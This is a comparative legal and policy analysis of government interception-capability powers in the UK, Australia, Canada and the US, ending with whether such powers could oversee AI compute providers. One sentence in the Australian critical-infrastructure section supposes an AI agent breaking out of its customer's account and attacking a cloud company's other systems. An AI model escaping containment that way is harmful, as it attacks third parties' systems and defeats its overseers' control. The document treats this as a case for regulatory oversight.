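Apple's challenge has five grounds, and the tribunal can decide two of them without examining the notice. One is whether the power covers interception outside the UK, as Stanciuc reports. Apple can't rely on being an American company alone, because the Act expressly allows notices to companies abroad, so its argument presumably concerns where the interception takes place. If that argument succeeded, it would undermine most of the January notice, and it might affect the September notice if Apple stores British customers' data in other countries.

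The other legal question is whether ministers can use a notice to regulate the security a company offers its customers. The Home Office can argue that Parliament must have expected some notices to reduce security, because the Act expressly mentions removing electronic protection. Apple could reply that removing protection from one customer's data under a warrant is different from preventing the company from selling a product it cannot unlock.

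The wording of the Act gives some support to both sides. A notice can concern electronic protection that the company applies or that someone else applies on its behalf. With Advanced Data Protection, Apple writes the software, but the customer turns the feature on and keeps the keys. If the tribunal decided that the customer applies the protection, the power might not cover it. That would be a large gap, since many encrypted services work similarly.

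Apple also complains that operators are treated unequally, because a notice is a targeted order. An industry-wide duty would apply equally to Apple and to other operators such as WhatsApp, which lets its users encrypt their backups.

Secrecy makes unequal treatment hard to prove. In March 2025 Apple and Google told American lawmakers that they could not say whether they had received UK notices, according to Computer Weekly. Apple therefore cannot find out whether its competitors are under the same obligations, though the tribunal could ask the Home Office in a closed session. Even if Apple were the only recipient, the Home Office could argue that different treatment is to be expected because the Act requires ministers to consider each company's users, costs and systems separately. That argument would be weaker if two companies offered nearly identical services and only one had a notice.

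The remaining grounds are more likely to need evidence about the notice itself, as is much of the campaigners' case. Privacy International and Liberty argue that the government's move violates customers' rights to privacy and free expression. Computer Weekly identifies one relevant precedent, *Podchasov v Russia* (2024), a case about the messaging service Telegram. In it, the European Court of Human Rights implied that systematically weakening encryption was a disproportionate interference with privacy. The case concerned Russian law, and the Home Office will probably argue that the UK's warrants and judicial approvals are much stronger safeguards.

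### How many UK notices exist

The Home Office doesn't tell Parliament how many companies have received notices. In June 2025 the Conservative MP David Davis said it should and accused the government of using national security as a "smokescreen".

The Apple case is probably unusual. People know about it because somebody told a newspaper, the company was willing to sue, and the product had customers worldwide. Many other recipients would be telephone and internet companies that have had interception systems for years and might have little reason to object. If ministers had given notices to twenty such companies and all had complied, the public record would look the same.

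It is therefore impossible to calculate how often UK notices lead to a dispute, or to a capability that the police use. After the November 2026 ruling, The News quoted a government spokesperson as saying that Apple had been helping the police and intelligence agencies "for several years, in accordance with the law". This suggests that warrants to Apple were already producing useful evidence, but it does not show how much the notice would add. Supporters of the notice would need to show how many investigations had failed because a suspect used Advanced Data Protection, and no such figure is public.

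### The Australian figures

Australia counts requests and notices by police forces and other interception agencies in its annual report on the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979. The figures for the first two reporting years, which end in June 2020, are small:

| Reporting year | Voluntary requests | Agencies making requests | Technical assistance notices | Technical capability notices |
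|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19, from 9 December | 7 | Australian Federal Police 5, New South Wales Police 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019–20 | 11 | New South Wales Police 7, Australian Federal Police 3, Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission 1 | 0 | 0 |

Two police forces made 17 of the 18 requests, so most agencies that could use the powers had not. The figures exclude ASIO and cannot show how often the powers protected national security in those years, or whether any agency has used compulsion since.

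A table of requests also leaves out their outcomes. Each request counts once, whether the company agreed immediately, negotiated for months or refused. The totals do not show how much work was involved either. One request might be for an explanation of a file format, and another for software that took engineers half a year to write.

### Why agencies might not use compulsion

One explanation is that voluntary help is enough. Companies have good reasons to agree, because they get immunity from civil claims and may be paid, and agencies avoid the delay of a capability notice. If nearly every company agrees, an agency has no reason to ask the Attorney-General for a notice.

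But a company may agree to a voluntary request because it could be compelled. If the Australian Federal Police sent the Toronto company such a request, the company's lawyers would point out that the police could follow a refusal with a compulsory assistance notice. The company might then agree without the police ever mentioning compulsion, and the annual report would record one voluntary request.

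The published totals don't show which of these two explanations is right, because both predict many requests and few notices. A count of refusals would help. If companies often refused and agencies still gave no notices, the threat of a notice could hardly be having much effect. Officials could also compare how often companies helped before and after the Act came into force in December 2018, though the comparison would be rough because agencies' needs and companies' encryption changed over the same period.

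A third explanation is that agencies do not need compulsory notices. The small number of requests gives this some support, since agencies would presumably have made more than 18 in nineteen months if they had badly needed new technical help. They also had other methods, including the carriers' standing interception duties and warrants to get into a suspect's device. However, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor accepted in 2020 that agencies needed nearly all the new powers, even though the police figures to that point contained no compulsory notices.

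A rarely used power can still be worth having, for example if one company holds the only evidence about a planned attack and refuses to help. But usage figures can't test this argument, because agencies could cite frequent use as evidence that they rely on the power and no use as evidence that they are keeping it for emergencies. Agencies that make the argument should be able to describe at least one case, if only in private to a watchdog, in which voluntary help failed or would have failed without the power behind it.

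Legal limits may explain the absence of capability notices in Australia better than any of this. The Attorney-General cannot order a company to become able to remove encryption or to build an interception capability for a telecommunications service. These are the two capabilities police have been most anxious to keep, and the UK reportedly demanded the first from Apple. An Australian agency could not lawfully obtain a notice requiring the same thing, so the absence of notices is not evidence that companies in Australia were more cooperative than Apple.

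The government may also have used the procedure even though the reported number of notices is zero. The Attorney-General could send a company a consultation notice, and the company could then agree to a voluntary request before the 28-day consultation period ended. The annual figures would include the request but not the consultation notice that prompted it. Publishing the number of consultation notices would be a small change that provided the most direct evidence of whether agencies get voluntary help by starting the process of compelling it.

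## What does each model do better in telecommunications?

An industry-wide duty works better where many companies sell much the same service, as telephone carriers do. The rule is public, competitors carry the same burden, and a suspect gains nothing by changing carrier. Notices work better for unusual services and new technology, which a general law can miss for years. Both methods create security risks, and American carriers have already suffered a serious breach. A country can use both, as Australia does, and Canada's Parliament is in the late stages of passing a law that would do the same.

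### How CALEA works

Under CALEA, every telecommunications carrier's equipment must be able to:

1. isolate one subscriber's communications and let the government intercept them as they happen, without picking up anyone else's
2. isolate the records of where those communications came from and went to, if the carrier can reasonably get them
3. deliver both in a format that the government can send to a place away from the carrier's premises
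4. do all this with little disturbance to the subscriber's service, while protecting other people's privacy and the secrecy of the interception

Each carrier decides how to meet these requirements. Congress barred law enforcement agencies from using CALEA to demand a specific design, or to stop a carrier from adopting any equipment, service or feature. A carrier also counts as compliant if it follows a published technical standard from an industry association. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, lists one such standard, J-STD-025, in its rules. Anyone who thinks a standard is inadequate, whether a privacy group or the FBI, can ask the FCC to write a better one.

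If a carrier doesn't comply with CALEA, the government has to go to court. The judge can order compliance only after finding that the police have no reasonable alternative, such as another carrier's facilities, and that the carrier can reasonably do what the law requires, or could have done so if it had started in time. So CALEA can also lead to an order against one named company, but a judge makes the order, and it can only enforce a rule that already applies to every carrier.

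Congress set two limits in 1994 that still matter. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's communications unless it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them, and the exemption for information services includes electronic messaging.

Congress also let the FCC extend CALEA to a service that replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, if that would be in the public interest. In 2005 the FCC used this power to cover broadband internet access and internet calling services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. It gave companies until May 2007 to comply.

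### Australia and Canada combine the two

Australia's Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 gives carriers a standing duty much like CALEA's. A carrier must make each kind of telecommunications service it supplies capable of interception and be able to deliver the results to the agencies. It files a plan every year showing how it will do this, and it can apply for an exemption. The carrier pays for the interception capability, and the agencies pay for delivery.

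Because an Australian capability notice cannot impose this duty, the public rule and the secret orders stay separate.

Canada has no comparable law yet. A witness supporting the current bill told a House of Commons committee that, apart from a licensing regime from the 1990s, companies' cooperation was "largely voluntary and uneven". The government first proposed a new law in 2025, in Part 15 of Bill C-2. It introduced a revised version in Bill C-22 in 2026, according to the law firm Fasken (2026). The House of Commons passed C-22 on 18 June 2026.

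The text it passed, the Parliament of Canada's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026), would create one set of duties for classes of "core providers" and a separate power to make orders:

| | Duties on core providers | Ministerial orders |
|---|---|---|
| Who they cover | Every company in a class that the cabinet adds to a list | One company, whether or not it is a core provider |
| Form | Public regulations | A confidential order |
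| Who decides | The cabinet | The Minister of Public Safety, with the Intelligence Commissioner's approval |
| The company's say | It can apply for a temporary exemption, and the duty doesn't apply until the minister decides | It can make representations before the minister makes the order |
| Duration | Until the cabinet changes the regulations | Up to two years |

The Intelligence Commissioner would have 30 days to review an order and would ask whether the minister's conclusions were reasonable. A company that ignored an order could face a fine of up to C$500,000, and each day would count as a separate offence.

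The Canadian duties and orders overlap much more than the Australian ones. An order could contain anything a regulation could, and would override it if the two conflicted. A minister could therefore publish one rule for all mobile carriers and secretly set a different one for a single carrier, which would weaken the main advantage of a public rule.

Neither a regulation nor an order could make a company introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into its service, which the bill defines as a weakness in encryption or similar protection that creates a credible risk of unauthorised access. Under another clause, similar to CALEA's, companies need not decrypt data unless they supplied the encryption and can undo it. On that wording, the Canadian government could not make the Toronto company unlock end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the users hold the keys. Even so, some of the technology companies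 warned that they might withdraw services from Canada if the bill passed unchanged, according to The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026).

On 25 November 2026 the Senate's national security committee sent the bill back to the full Senate with eleven amendments. Geist (2026), a law professor and critic of the bill, counts eight that the government supported in *Doubling Down on Metadata*. The other three include a "necessary and proportionate" requirement and a new definition of systemic vulnerability. The new definition drops the requirement that a risk be based on recognised international standards, but still excludes risks that affect only people under a warrant. The final text could still change, because the bill needs a third reading in the Senate before it returns to the House of Commons (Bronskill 2026, *Un comité sénatoriale modifie le projet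 de loi sur «l'accès légal»*).

### Coverage and gaps

CALEA leaves few gaps among the companies it covers, and the police don't have to predict which network a suspect will choose. But if the suspect switches from telephone calls to a messaging app, the app's owner falls outside CALEA's definition of a covered company and has no duties under the law.

Notices can reach that app. But a company doesn't have to build any technical capability until ministers decide it is important enough for a notice, so a criminal network could use a new app for months before officials hear of it.

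An industry-wide duty has the opposite problem of covering companies that the police may never need. A rural carrier with 3,000 customers must have the same four capabilities as a national one, even if no agency has ever brought it a wiretap order. The FCC can exempt a class of carriers after consulting the US Attorney General, but the duty applies until it does. British ministers can avoid this waste, since the notices code encourages them to choose companies that must repeatedly act on warrants.

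### Equal treatment of competitors

Every American carrier must build the same capability, so none can advertise itself as the network the police can't tap, and none loses customers to a rival for complying. A notice can burden one company but not its competitors, which is one of Apple's complaints in its case against the Home Office.

CALEA's equal treatment applies only to the companies it covers. A telephone company must be able to hand over a customer's calls, but a messaging app can offer voice calls to the same customer without that duty. The FCC's 2005 decision extended the duty to internet calling services that connect to the telephone network, but not to calls that stay within an app.

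The same rule can also cost a small company more per customer, because it has fewer customers to share the expense. Congress partly allowed for this by requiring the FCC to consider a carrier's financial resources and the effect on competition when the carrier says it can't reasonably comply.

With a notice, the government can adapt the obligation to the company. This is fairer when companies differ, for example if one already holds its customers' encryption keys and another doesn't. But if competitors and customers don't know that the government has treated two companies differently, they can't check whether it had a good reason.

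### Cost and who pays

Congress split the cost of CALEA according to the age of the equipment. For anything a carrier had deployed by 1 January 1995, the government could either pay the reasonable cost of modifying it or treat it as compliant until the carrier replaced it or significantly upgraded it. Congress authorised $500 million to carry out the Act over four financial years.

For newer equipment, the carrier pays unless the FCC decides that compliance isn't reasonably achievable. The Attorney General can then agree to cover the extra cost. If the Attorney General doesn't, the carrier counts as compliant without doing the work.

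Under this arrangement, the government has to weigh the cost only in the hardest cases. In ordinary cases carriers pay, and probably pass the cost on to their customers, so no agency has to decide whether a wiretap function is worth the money. Governments that use notices face that question every time, because the British government must contribute something and the Australian government normally pays a company's reasonable costs.

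An industry-wide duty should still cost each company less, because equipment makers can design a wiretap function once, to a common standard, and sell it to every carrier. CALEA requires them to supply it at a reasonable charge. A company with its own unusual software has no one to share the development cost with. If a function cost $20 million to develop, forty carriers could pay $500,000 each, but a company that built it alone under a notice would need the full $20 million from its own funds or the government's.

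### Predictability for engineers

Engineers at American carriers can read the technical standard before they design a network. Congress also gave carriers four years after CALEA became law to meet its capability requirements, and they could ask the FCC for extensions of up to two years. If the Attorney General increases the number of simultaneous interceptions that carriers must be able to handle, the new figure has to be public and carriers have at least three years to prepare.

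Engineers at the Toronto company would know less about their obligations in the UK. They could read the 2018 Regulations, but they couldn't find out whether the company would ever receive a notice, or whether a review would block a new feature just before launch. CALEA gives agencies no power to block a feature in this way.

However, an industry-wide duty is predictable only if legislators say what it requires. Canadian senators heard in October 2026 that the regulations needed to implement C-22 fully might take years (Geist, *Years of Uncertainty*, 2026). The bill's list of core provider classes is blank, so senators don't know which companies the duties will cover, what those companies will have to build, or what it will cost. Congress avoided most of this uncertainty by putting the four capabilities in CALEA itself and leaving only the engineering to industry.

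A notice can be more precise than either law because officials discuss the design with the company first. By contrast, a carrier under CALEA has to work out for itself what counts as "reasonably available" call information if no standard defines it.

### Speed and fit with new technology

CALEA took eleven years to reach broadband, and companies had another two years to comply. More than thirty years after Congress passed it, the law still does not cover messaging apps. This slowness is partly deliberate, since Congress chose to exempt information services, but it also means that the law has less effect as people move their conversations off telephone networks.

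A government can respond to a new service with a notice within months, or weeks in an emergency, but building the capability may take much longer, particularly if it needs new software.

A well-funded company with a global product can use legal challenges to make a targeted notice about as slow as legislation, as Apple's unresolved case shows. A small company that can't afford years of litigation is more likely to comply quickly, whether or not it has good grounds to object.

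Speed may also determine whether regulations or ministerial orders matter more in Canada. The passed text doesn't require the cabinet to make regulations before the minister can make an order. If the regulations take years, confidential orders could be the main way to impose capabilities in the meantime, even though the government describes them as a supplement to general rules.

### Security risk

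A capability that lets the police listen to a customer's calls can also help a spy. CALEA required every carrier to build one into its network, so spies have many places to attack, and some carriers defend theirs better than others.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group, showed how valuable carriers' systems are. According to the FCC (2025), the group is sponsored by China and had infiltrated at least eight American communications companies. The infiltration became public in September 2024, and that October newspapers reported that the hackers had reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

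The FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed part of this in a joint statement in November 2024. They said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

The official statement supports the claim that the data the hackers stole included wiretap information. It doesn't establish that they got into the networks through equipment built for CALEA, and a hacker who controls a carrier's network can steal call records without that equipment. But information about court orders is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it may show which of its agents the FBI is watching.

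The US regulator, the FCC, has since reversed its response. In January 2025 it ruled that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access and interception, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025). The FCC also proposed new cybersecurity rules. In February, three trade associations asked it to reconsider, and on 20 November 2025 the commissioners voted two to one to rescind the ruling and withdraw the proposals.

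In a news release, the FCC (2025) justified the reversal by calling the earlier ruling unlawful and ineffective and noting that carriers had strengthened their security during months of talks. The three associations' *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (USTelecom, 2025) argues that companies need to be able to adapt quickly to changing threats. *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025) objects that the attack showed "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix the weaknesses the hackers used.

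CALEA's security section covers who can activate an interception inside a carrier's switching premises, so reading it as a duty to defend the whole network is a stretch. But if the section is as narrow as the FCC now believes, then Congress required carriers to build a wiretap function without giving them an equally clear duty to protect everything around it, and Gomez's objection still stands.

The reversal may not be final. The GAO (2026), Congress's audit office, decided that the FCC's order falls under a law requiring agencies to submit new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. The decision is procedural and does not settle what CALEA requires.

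Notices have an advantage here because officials can adapt the UK code's security measures to the one company that receives the notice. Security rules that suited every carrier would be harder to write, and the industry raised this objection to the January 2025 ruling.

A mistake made under a notice to a global company could do much wider damage, since one stolen tool might work on customers in every country. Secrecy would also make it harder for independent researchers to look for faults, whereas anyone can study a published CALEA standard and ask the FCC to correct it. There is no public record of hackers stealing a capability that a company built under a UK notice, but this is weak reassurance because companies can't disclose that such a capability exists.

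The type of capability probably matters more than the legal method. CALEA doesn't require carriers to hold keys to their customers' encrypted messages, so hackers inside the carriers' networks couldn't read messages sent through end-to-end encrypted apps. In December 2024 CISA advised senior officials and other likely targets to use such apps. A notice requiring an app's owner to be able to read its users' messages would weaken the protection the US government was recommending.

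### Public accountability

An American can read CALEA and the technical standards to learn what the government can require of a telephone company. The Attorney General must publish an annual report on how much the government paid each carrier and for which equipment. CALEA requires public notice and comment before the Attorney General increases the number of interceptions that carriers must be able to handle.

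Notices offer much less. The UK publishes no count of them, and Australia's public totals may leave out its security service.

The Canadian bill would go further than either country's law. The minister would have to publish an annual report giving the number of orders, the classes of companies that received them, the capabilities they required and the number of orders the Intelligence Commissioner refused to approve. The minister could redact the report but would have to give the full version to a committee of parliamentarians and an independent review agency. The minister would also have to let a company disclose an order to a Canadian regulator if the information is relevant to the regulator's work.

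A weakness of industry-wide duties is that they can continue indefinitely without anyone having to justify them again. CALEA, for example, has no expiry date. UK ministers must renew a notice every two years, although the public doesn't see the reasons. Canada would both limit orders to two years and have Parliament review the whole law after three years.

### The best case for each, and the reply

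The strongest argument for an industry-wide duty is that the people it affects can debate it before it becomes law. A company can object to the wording, a rival can ask for the same treatment, and voters can blame their representatives for the result. With a notice, a minister and a judge can decide in private that a service used by millions should become easier for the authorities to access.

Legislators writing rules for a whole industry may impose far more than the police need. Canada's bill would let the cabinet make core providers keep certain metadata (records about communications, but not their content) about all their customers for up to six months. An amendment in the Senate committee would have limited this to data that companies already collect, but it failed. Geist reports that an assistant commissioner of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police told senators that it "becomes problematic"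 if a provider says collecting such data doesn't fit its business model. An order to the one or two companies whose records investigators lack would affect far fewer people.

This reply works better against broad data-retention duties than against CALEA, because CALEA's four capabilities do not in themselves require carriers to keep records on people who are not under suspicion.

The best argument for notices is proportionality, because officials can fit a demand to one company's circumstances, which a legislature can't do for hundreds of companies. If only three companies hold the evidence investigators need, it makes little sense to put the same burden on several hundred others.

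Critics can reply that a notice to one company with hundreds of millions of customers can affect more people than most national laws, and that the customers who would object may not know about it. Parliament could meet part of this objection by debating each type of capability in public and leaving ministers to decide only which companies need it.

In the UK, Parliament approved general obligations in the 2018 Regulations, and later notices apply them to particular companies. How well this works depends on the capability. Intercepting a telephone line means much the same at every carrier, so one public debate can settle whether the police should be able to do it. Removing encryption, however, may mean using a key that one company already holds or redesigning another company's product worldwide, and members of Parliament who approved the general obligation could not have known which of these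 a later notice would require.

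## Could today's powers be used on a compute provider?

The UK and Australia could probably serve notices on most compute providers, but those notices could require few of the five oversight features. Both notice laws are broad enough that they almost certainly cover a cloud company, and probably cover a company that rents machines to one AI developer. The harder problem is that notices exist to help agencies gather information about suspects, while AI oversight mostly concerns customers who are not suspected of anything. Critical infrastructure laws come closer to letting a minister order a provider to stop a job, though usually only when there is a national security threat or a serious incident.

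No UK or Australian court has ruled on whether a technical capability notice can be given to a company that rents out computing power for AI, so the answer depends on the wording of each country's statutes.

### "Telecommunications operators" in the UK

Section 261 of the UK Act defines a telecommunications operator as anyone who "offers or provides a telecommunications service to persons in the United Kingdom", or who controls or provides a telecommunication system that is at least partly in the UK. A service counts if it includes "facilitating the creation, management or storage of communications transmitted, or that may be transmitted" over such a system. A communication can be "data of any description".

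A public cloud company fits this easily. Its customers store files on its servers and send them over the internet, and the Home Office code mentions cloud-based services.

Suppose a company near Cardiff rents 10,000 AI chips to a single AI developer. It supplies the machines, electricity and a network connection, and the developer installs everything else. The company could argue that it rents out calculating machines rather than a telecommunication system, which must exist "for the purpose of facilitating the transmission of communications". The government could reply that the developer can use the machines only by sending data to them, and getting results back, over a network the company provides. It could add that the chips in a training cluster constantly exchange data with one another. A communication can pass "between things" under the Act, so the network joining the chips is arguably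 a telecommunication system too, and the company controls it.

The government would probably win on the wording. But its argument about the chips' own network would also cover an AI developer that owned its data centre and rented nothing to anyone, as well as almost any office with a few connected computers. A judge might hesitate to read the definition that broadly. If a judge accepted that reading, it would close the loophole that worried Heim and colleagues, in which a developer escapes oversight by keeping its computing in-house.

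Some data centre owners have a better case for falling outside the definition. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes the huge sites that cloud companies build from "co-location" sites, whose operators rent space to customers. If the operator supplies only space, power and cooling, and customers bring their own machines and network connections, it is hard to see what telecommunications service the operator provides.

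The 10,000-user threshold matters even more for AI. The Cardiff company has one customer, so a notice could require it only to be able to supply communications data. The government might try to count everyone who uses the developer's chatbot, but the developer provides that service, not the Cardiff company. The operator of one of the largest AI clusters in the country could therefore have lighter obligations than a modest messaging app.

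*The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* exempt financial services, so a trading firm that ran an AI cluster solely for its own business probably could not be given a UK technical capability notice.

### "Designated communications providers" in Australia

The Australian definition is wider and clearer. Part 15's list of businesses includes any company that provides an electronic service with "one or more end-users in Australia". An electronic service includes one that "allows end-users to access material using a carriage service", which usually means over the internet. Material includes data in any form. A public cloud with an Australian customer is clearly on the list, and so is the Cardiff company if one of the developer's engineers logs in from Sydney.

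Another item covers any service that "facilitates, or is ancillary or incidental to" an electronic service with a user in Australia. If the developer runs its chatbot on the Cardiff machines and one Australian uses it, the Cardiff company comes under Part 15 even if it has no Australian customers. While the developer is only training the model, that item might not apply, because there is no chatbot to facilitate yet. A company with its machines in Melbourne would still be covered during training, because the list also includes companies that supply data processing devices for use in Australia.

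### Testing the five features

Both countries limit what a notice can require a company that meets the definition to build. A UK notice must support one of the warrants or authorisations listed in section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*. An Australian notice must serve law enforcement or national security and call for a type of help listed in Part 15.

| Oversight feature | UK notice | Australian notice | Basis |
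|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Partly: the company may have to be able to hand over customers' details, but not to vet them | Doubtful | Interpretation; no ruling |
| Training reports | Only about particular customers in an investigation, unless an agency has a bulk warrant | Doubtful as a regular duty | Interpretation; no ruling |
| Workload classification | Arguable | Probably, for a suspect's job | Interpretation; no ruling |
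| Suspension | No | Possibly, to support a police warrant | UK: the Act's wording. Australia: interpretation; no ruling |
| Location verification | Probably, on request | Probably, on request | Interpretation; no ruling |

**Identity checks.** In the UK, communications data includes data that "identifies or describes" a customer and relates to the service the customer receives. It also includes data that the company does not hold but could obtain. A notice could therefore require the Cardiff company to be able to tell the police who its customer is. A know-your-customer check goes further, because the provider has to verify the customer's identity, trace the customer's owners and turn some customers away. A notice could not require the provider to turn customers away, because a communications data authorisation does not call for that.

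An Australian capability notice cannot make a company keep certain data, including a subscriber's name, address and billing details. Parliament wrote that limit with telecommunications services in mind, so it might not protect a cloud company. Even then, the Attorney-General would have to be satisfied that vetting every customer was a reasonable and proportionate way to help fight serious crime or protect national security.

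**Training reports.** A record that a customer ran 10,000 chips from 1 to 12 March looks like "events data" under the UK Act, meaning data that describes "one or more entities engaging in a specific activity at a specific time". But an ordinary authorisation to obtain this data has to be for a specific investigation or operation, and training a large AI model is not a crime. The agency would need to be investigating somebody already, but training reports are meant to tell the government about models it did not know to ask about.

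A bulk acquisition warrant might avoid this problem. It lets an intelligence agency obtain communications data about large numbers of people if a minister and a Judicial Commissioner accept that this is necessary, chiefly for national security. On a literal reading, an agency could use one to request the usage records of every customer above a certain size from a cloud company, and a notice could require the company to be able to supply them. This would be a strange use of a power that agencies normally defend as a way of finding hostile networks in telephone and internet records.

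Part 15's list includes supplying technical information, so ASIO could argue that reports on large training runs would help to safeguard national security. It would have difficulty with the proportionality test, which takes account of intrusion on people the agencies have no interest in, because a report on every large customer would mostly be about such people.

**Workload classification.** The Cardiff company's electricity readings are not part of anyone's communications. An agency would have to argue that they count because they are about a customer and relate to the service that customer receives. That argument is possible but untested.

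Equipment interference provides a stronger legal basis, since it covers obtaining information from a computer. A notice could require a large cloud company to be able to help an agency look inside a customer's rented machines. UK law therefore gives clearer support for reading a customer's code than for measuring the customer's electricity use, even though most customers would much prefer the measurement. The minister must consider whether a less intrusive method would do, but can require that method only if the law allows it.

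Part 15 fits classification better, because its list of assistance includes installing and using equipment and helping to develop a capability. A classifier that works from power and network signals doesn't weaken encryption, so the ban on systemic weaknesses should not apply. If ASIO suspected that a foreign front company was renting chips to train a model for cyber attacks, it could ask for a notice requiring the provider to be able to tell whether the company's job was a training run. ASIO would have a weaker case for making the provider classify every customer's jobs all the time.

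A UK technical capability notice cannot require a compute provider to build a way to suspend a customer's service. Every warrant or authorisation that a notice can support is for obtaining information, and none requires a company to stop serving a customer.

The UK's separate national security notice might do what a technical capability notice can't. Under section 252 of the Act, the minister can order an operator in the UK to take any steps they consider necessary for national security, including steps to deal with an emergency. Read literally, this power covers turning off a customer's machines. A Judicial Commissioner would have to approve the notice, and the company could not reveal it. A court might object that the section is mainly about helping the intelligence services do their work. There is no public evidence that a minister has used such a notice on a data centre.

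Since 2021 the Australian Federal Police and the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission have been able to get a data disruption warrant, which lets them alter or delete data on a computer to frustrate a serious offence. The Attorney-General could plausibly require a provider to be able to help with such warrants, and deleting a job's files would stop the job. This would work against a criminal renting chips, but not against a lawful developer whose model had become dangerous, unless someone was committing an offence.

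**Location verification.** UK communications data also covers "the architecture of a telecommunication system", as long as the data is not about a specific person. Where a company keeps its machines seems to qualify. But the export control problem is usually that a buyer has moved chips elsewhere, and a notice to the seller would achieve little if the seller no longer controlled them. A chip maker is also not obviously a telecommunications operator. Australia's list includes manufacturers and suppliers of data processing devices for use in Australia, so its Attorney-General could approach the chip maker directly. Breaking export controls can be an offence serious enough to justify a notice.

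### Powers aimed at infrastructure

Other laws let ministers give infrastructure companies orders that aren't linked to a warrant. These powers generally get less scrutiny from judges than a UK notice does, but some of them produce more public information.

| Power | Who decides | What they can order | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial direction, Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (Australia) | The Home Affairs Minister, after an adverse security assessment by ASIO | Doing, or not doing, a specified thing | An annual report to Parliament covers the directions |
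| Serious incident powers, same Act | The Home Affairs Minister authorises the department's Secretary | Supplying information, or taking or stopping an action | No general duty to publish; the Secretary reports to the parliamentary intelligence committee |
| Duties on a "system of national significance", same Act | The Minister declares the system; the Secretary sets the duties | Security exercises, vulnerability tests, reports on the system or reporting software | The declaration is secret |
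| Designated vendor direction, Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 (UK) | The Secretary of State | Limits on how public telecommunications companies use a named supplier | The direction goes before Parliament unless national security prevents it |
| Direction to a regulated company, Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK, not yet law) | The Secretary of State | Steps to deal with a risk to national security | Directions go before Parliament, with redactions where needed |

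### Australia's critical infrastructure law

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers the data storage and processing sector, but not every data centre in it. A commercial provider's asset counts as critical mainly if the provider knowingly uses it primarily to serve government bodies or to handle important data for operators of other critical infrastructure. A public cloud region full of government departments qualifies, but a Melbourne data centre where a provider rents chips to one private AI developer probably doesn't, however large it is. The Minister can still privately declare such a data centre critical if it matters enough to the country's stability, defence or security.

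The Minister's power to give directions is worded broadly enough to make a provider stop serving a particular customer, but it applies only in narrow circumstances. The Minister must first try to negotiate with the provider in good faith, conclude that no other regulatory system would solve the problem, and have the adverse assessment from ASIO. The Minister must also consider the cost to the provider and the effects on customers and competition. The power would be hard to use against a reputable cloud company with a dangerous customer, because ASIO would have to find a security problem with the company itself.

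In an emergency, the serious incident powers avoid that difficulty. They apply when an incident has affected, is affecting or is about to affect a critical asset and could seriously harm the country's stability, defence or national security. If a company is unwilling or unable to respond properly, the Secretary can order it to act or stop acting, under an authorisation that lasts at most 20 days. The Secretary could probably order a cloud company to shut down an AI agent that broke out of its customer's account and attacked the company's other systems. The powers would not cover a training run that harmed nobody's systems, because that would not be an incident.

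The powers over systems of national significance come closest to building oversight into a data centre in advance. Once the Minister has declared such a system, the Secretary can require its operator to report regularly on how its computers are running. If the operator isn't technically able to, the Secretary can require it to install software that sends the information to the Australian Signals Directorate. This technically resembles a training report, but the information must help officials decide whether to use their powers under the Act, and it can't include personal information. So the government could more easily collect signs of a break-in at a cloud company than a list of who was training large models.

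### The Huawei directions

In October 2022 the British government used the 2021 Act against Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. It published a notice designating the company a risky vendor and directed 35 telecommunications companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. After consulting the companies, it had extended some earlier deadlines, including the one for removing Huawei from the most sensitive central parts of the networks.

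The action against Huawei differs in structure from a technical capability notice, because the government names a supplier it distrusts but directs its orders at that supplier's customers. Anyone could read what those companies had to do and by when. There was little point in hiding from Huawei that its customers had to replace its equipment, so the secrecy of UK capability notices is a choice that fits their purpose.

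These directions barely apply to AI, because only providers of public communications networks or services can receive one. If the government designated a cloud company as a vendor, telephone companies might have to stop using its servers, but its AI customers could keep using them.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would cover data centres directly, but it had not become law by late November 2026. The Commons passed it on 16 June 2026 and a Lords committee began examining it on 1 September, according to UK Parliament's page on the bill. It then reached report stage in the Lords, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. It still needs a third reading there, and the Commons must agree to any changes the Lords make.

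The Bill would extend existing cyber security rules, which already apply to cloud computing services, to data centres above a certain size. The threshold is a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for a data centre that a company runs solely for its own needs, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise these data centres. An AI chip and its share of the server draw roughly 1.3 kilowatts, so the Cardiff company's 10,000 chips would need about 13 megawatts. That exceeds both thresholds, so the rules would apply even if an AI developer owned the chips and used them only for its own work.

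Measuring electricity is a better way to find large AI sites than counting users, so this Bill would fully cover the Cardiff company, which largely escapes the notice regime. The Bill fits less well when a small AI cloud company rents space in someone else's building. The landlord would be responsible for the data centre, but it knows nothing about the jobs running there and could stop one only by cutting the power. The cloud company could stop the job easily, but the digital service rules exempt small firms. An amendment by Baroness Kidron would let officials override that exemption when a small firm poses a disproportionate risk, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

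In another amendment, she asks whether the definition of a digital service includes generative AI models. The Bill currently covers the company that runs the machines more clearly than the company that makes the model.

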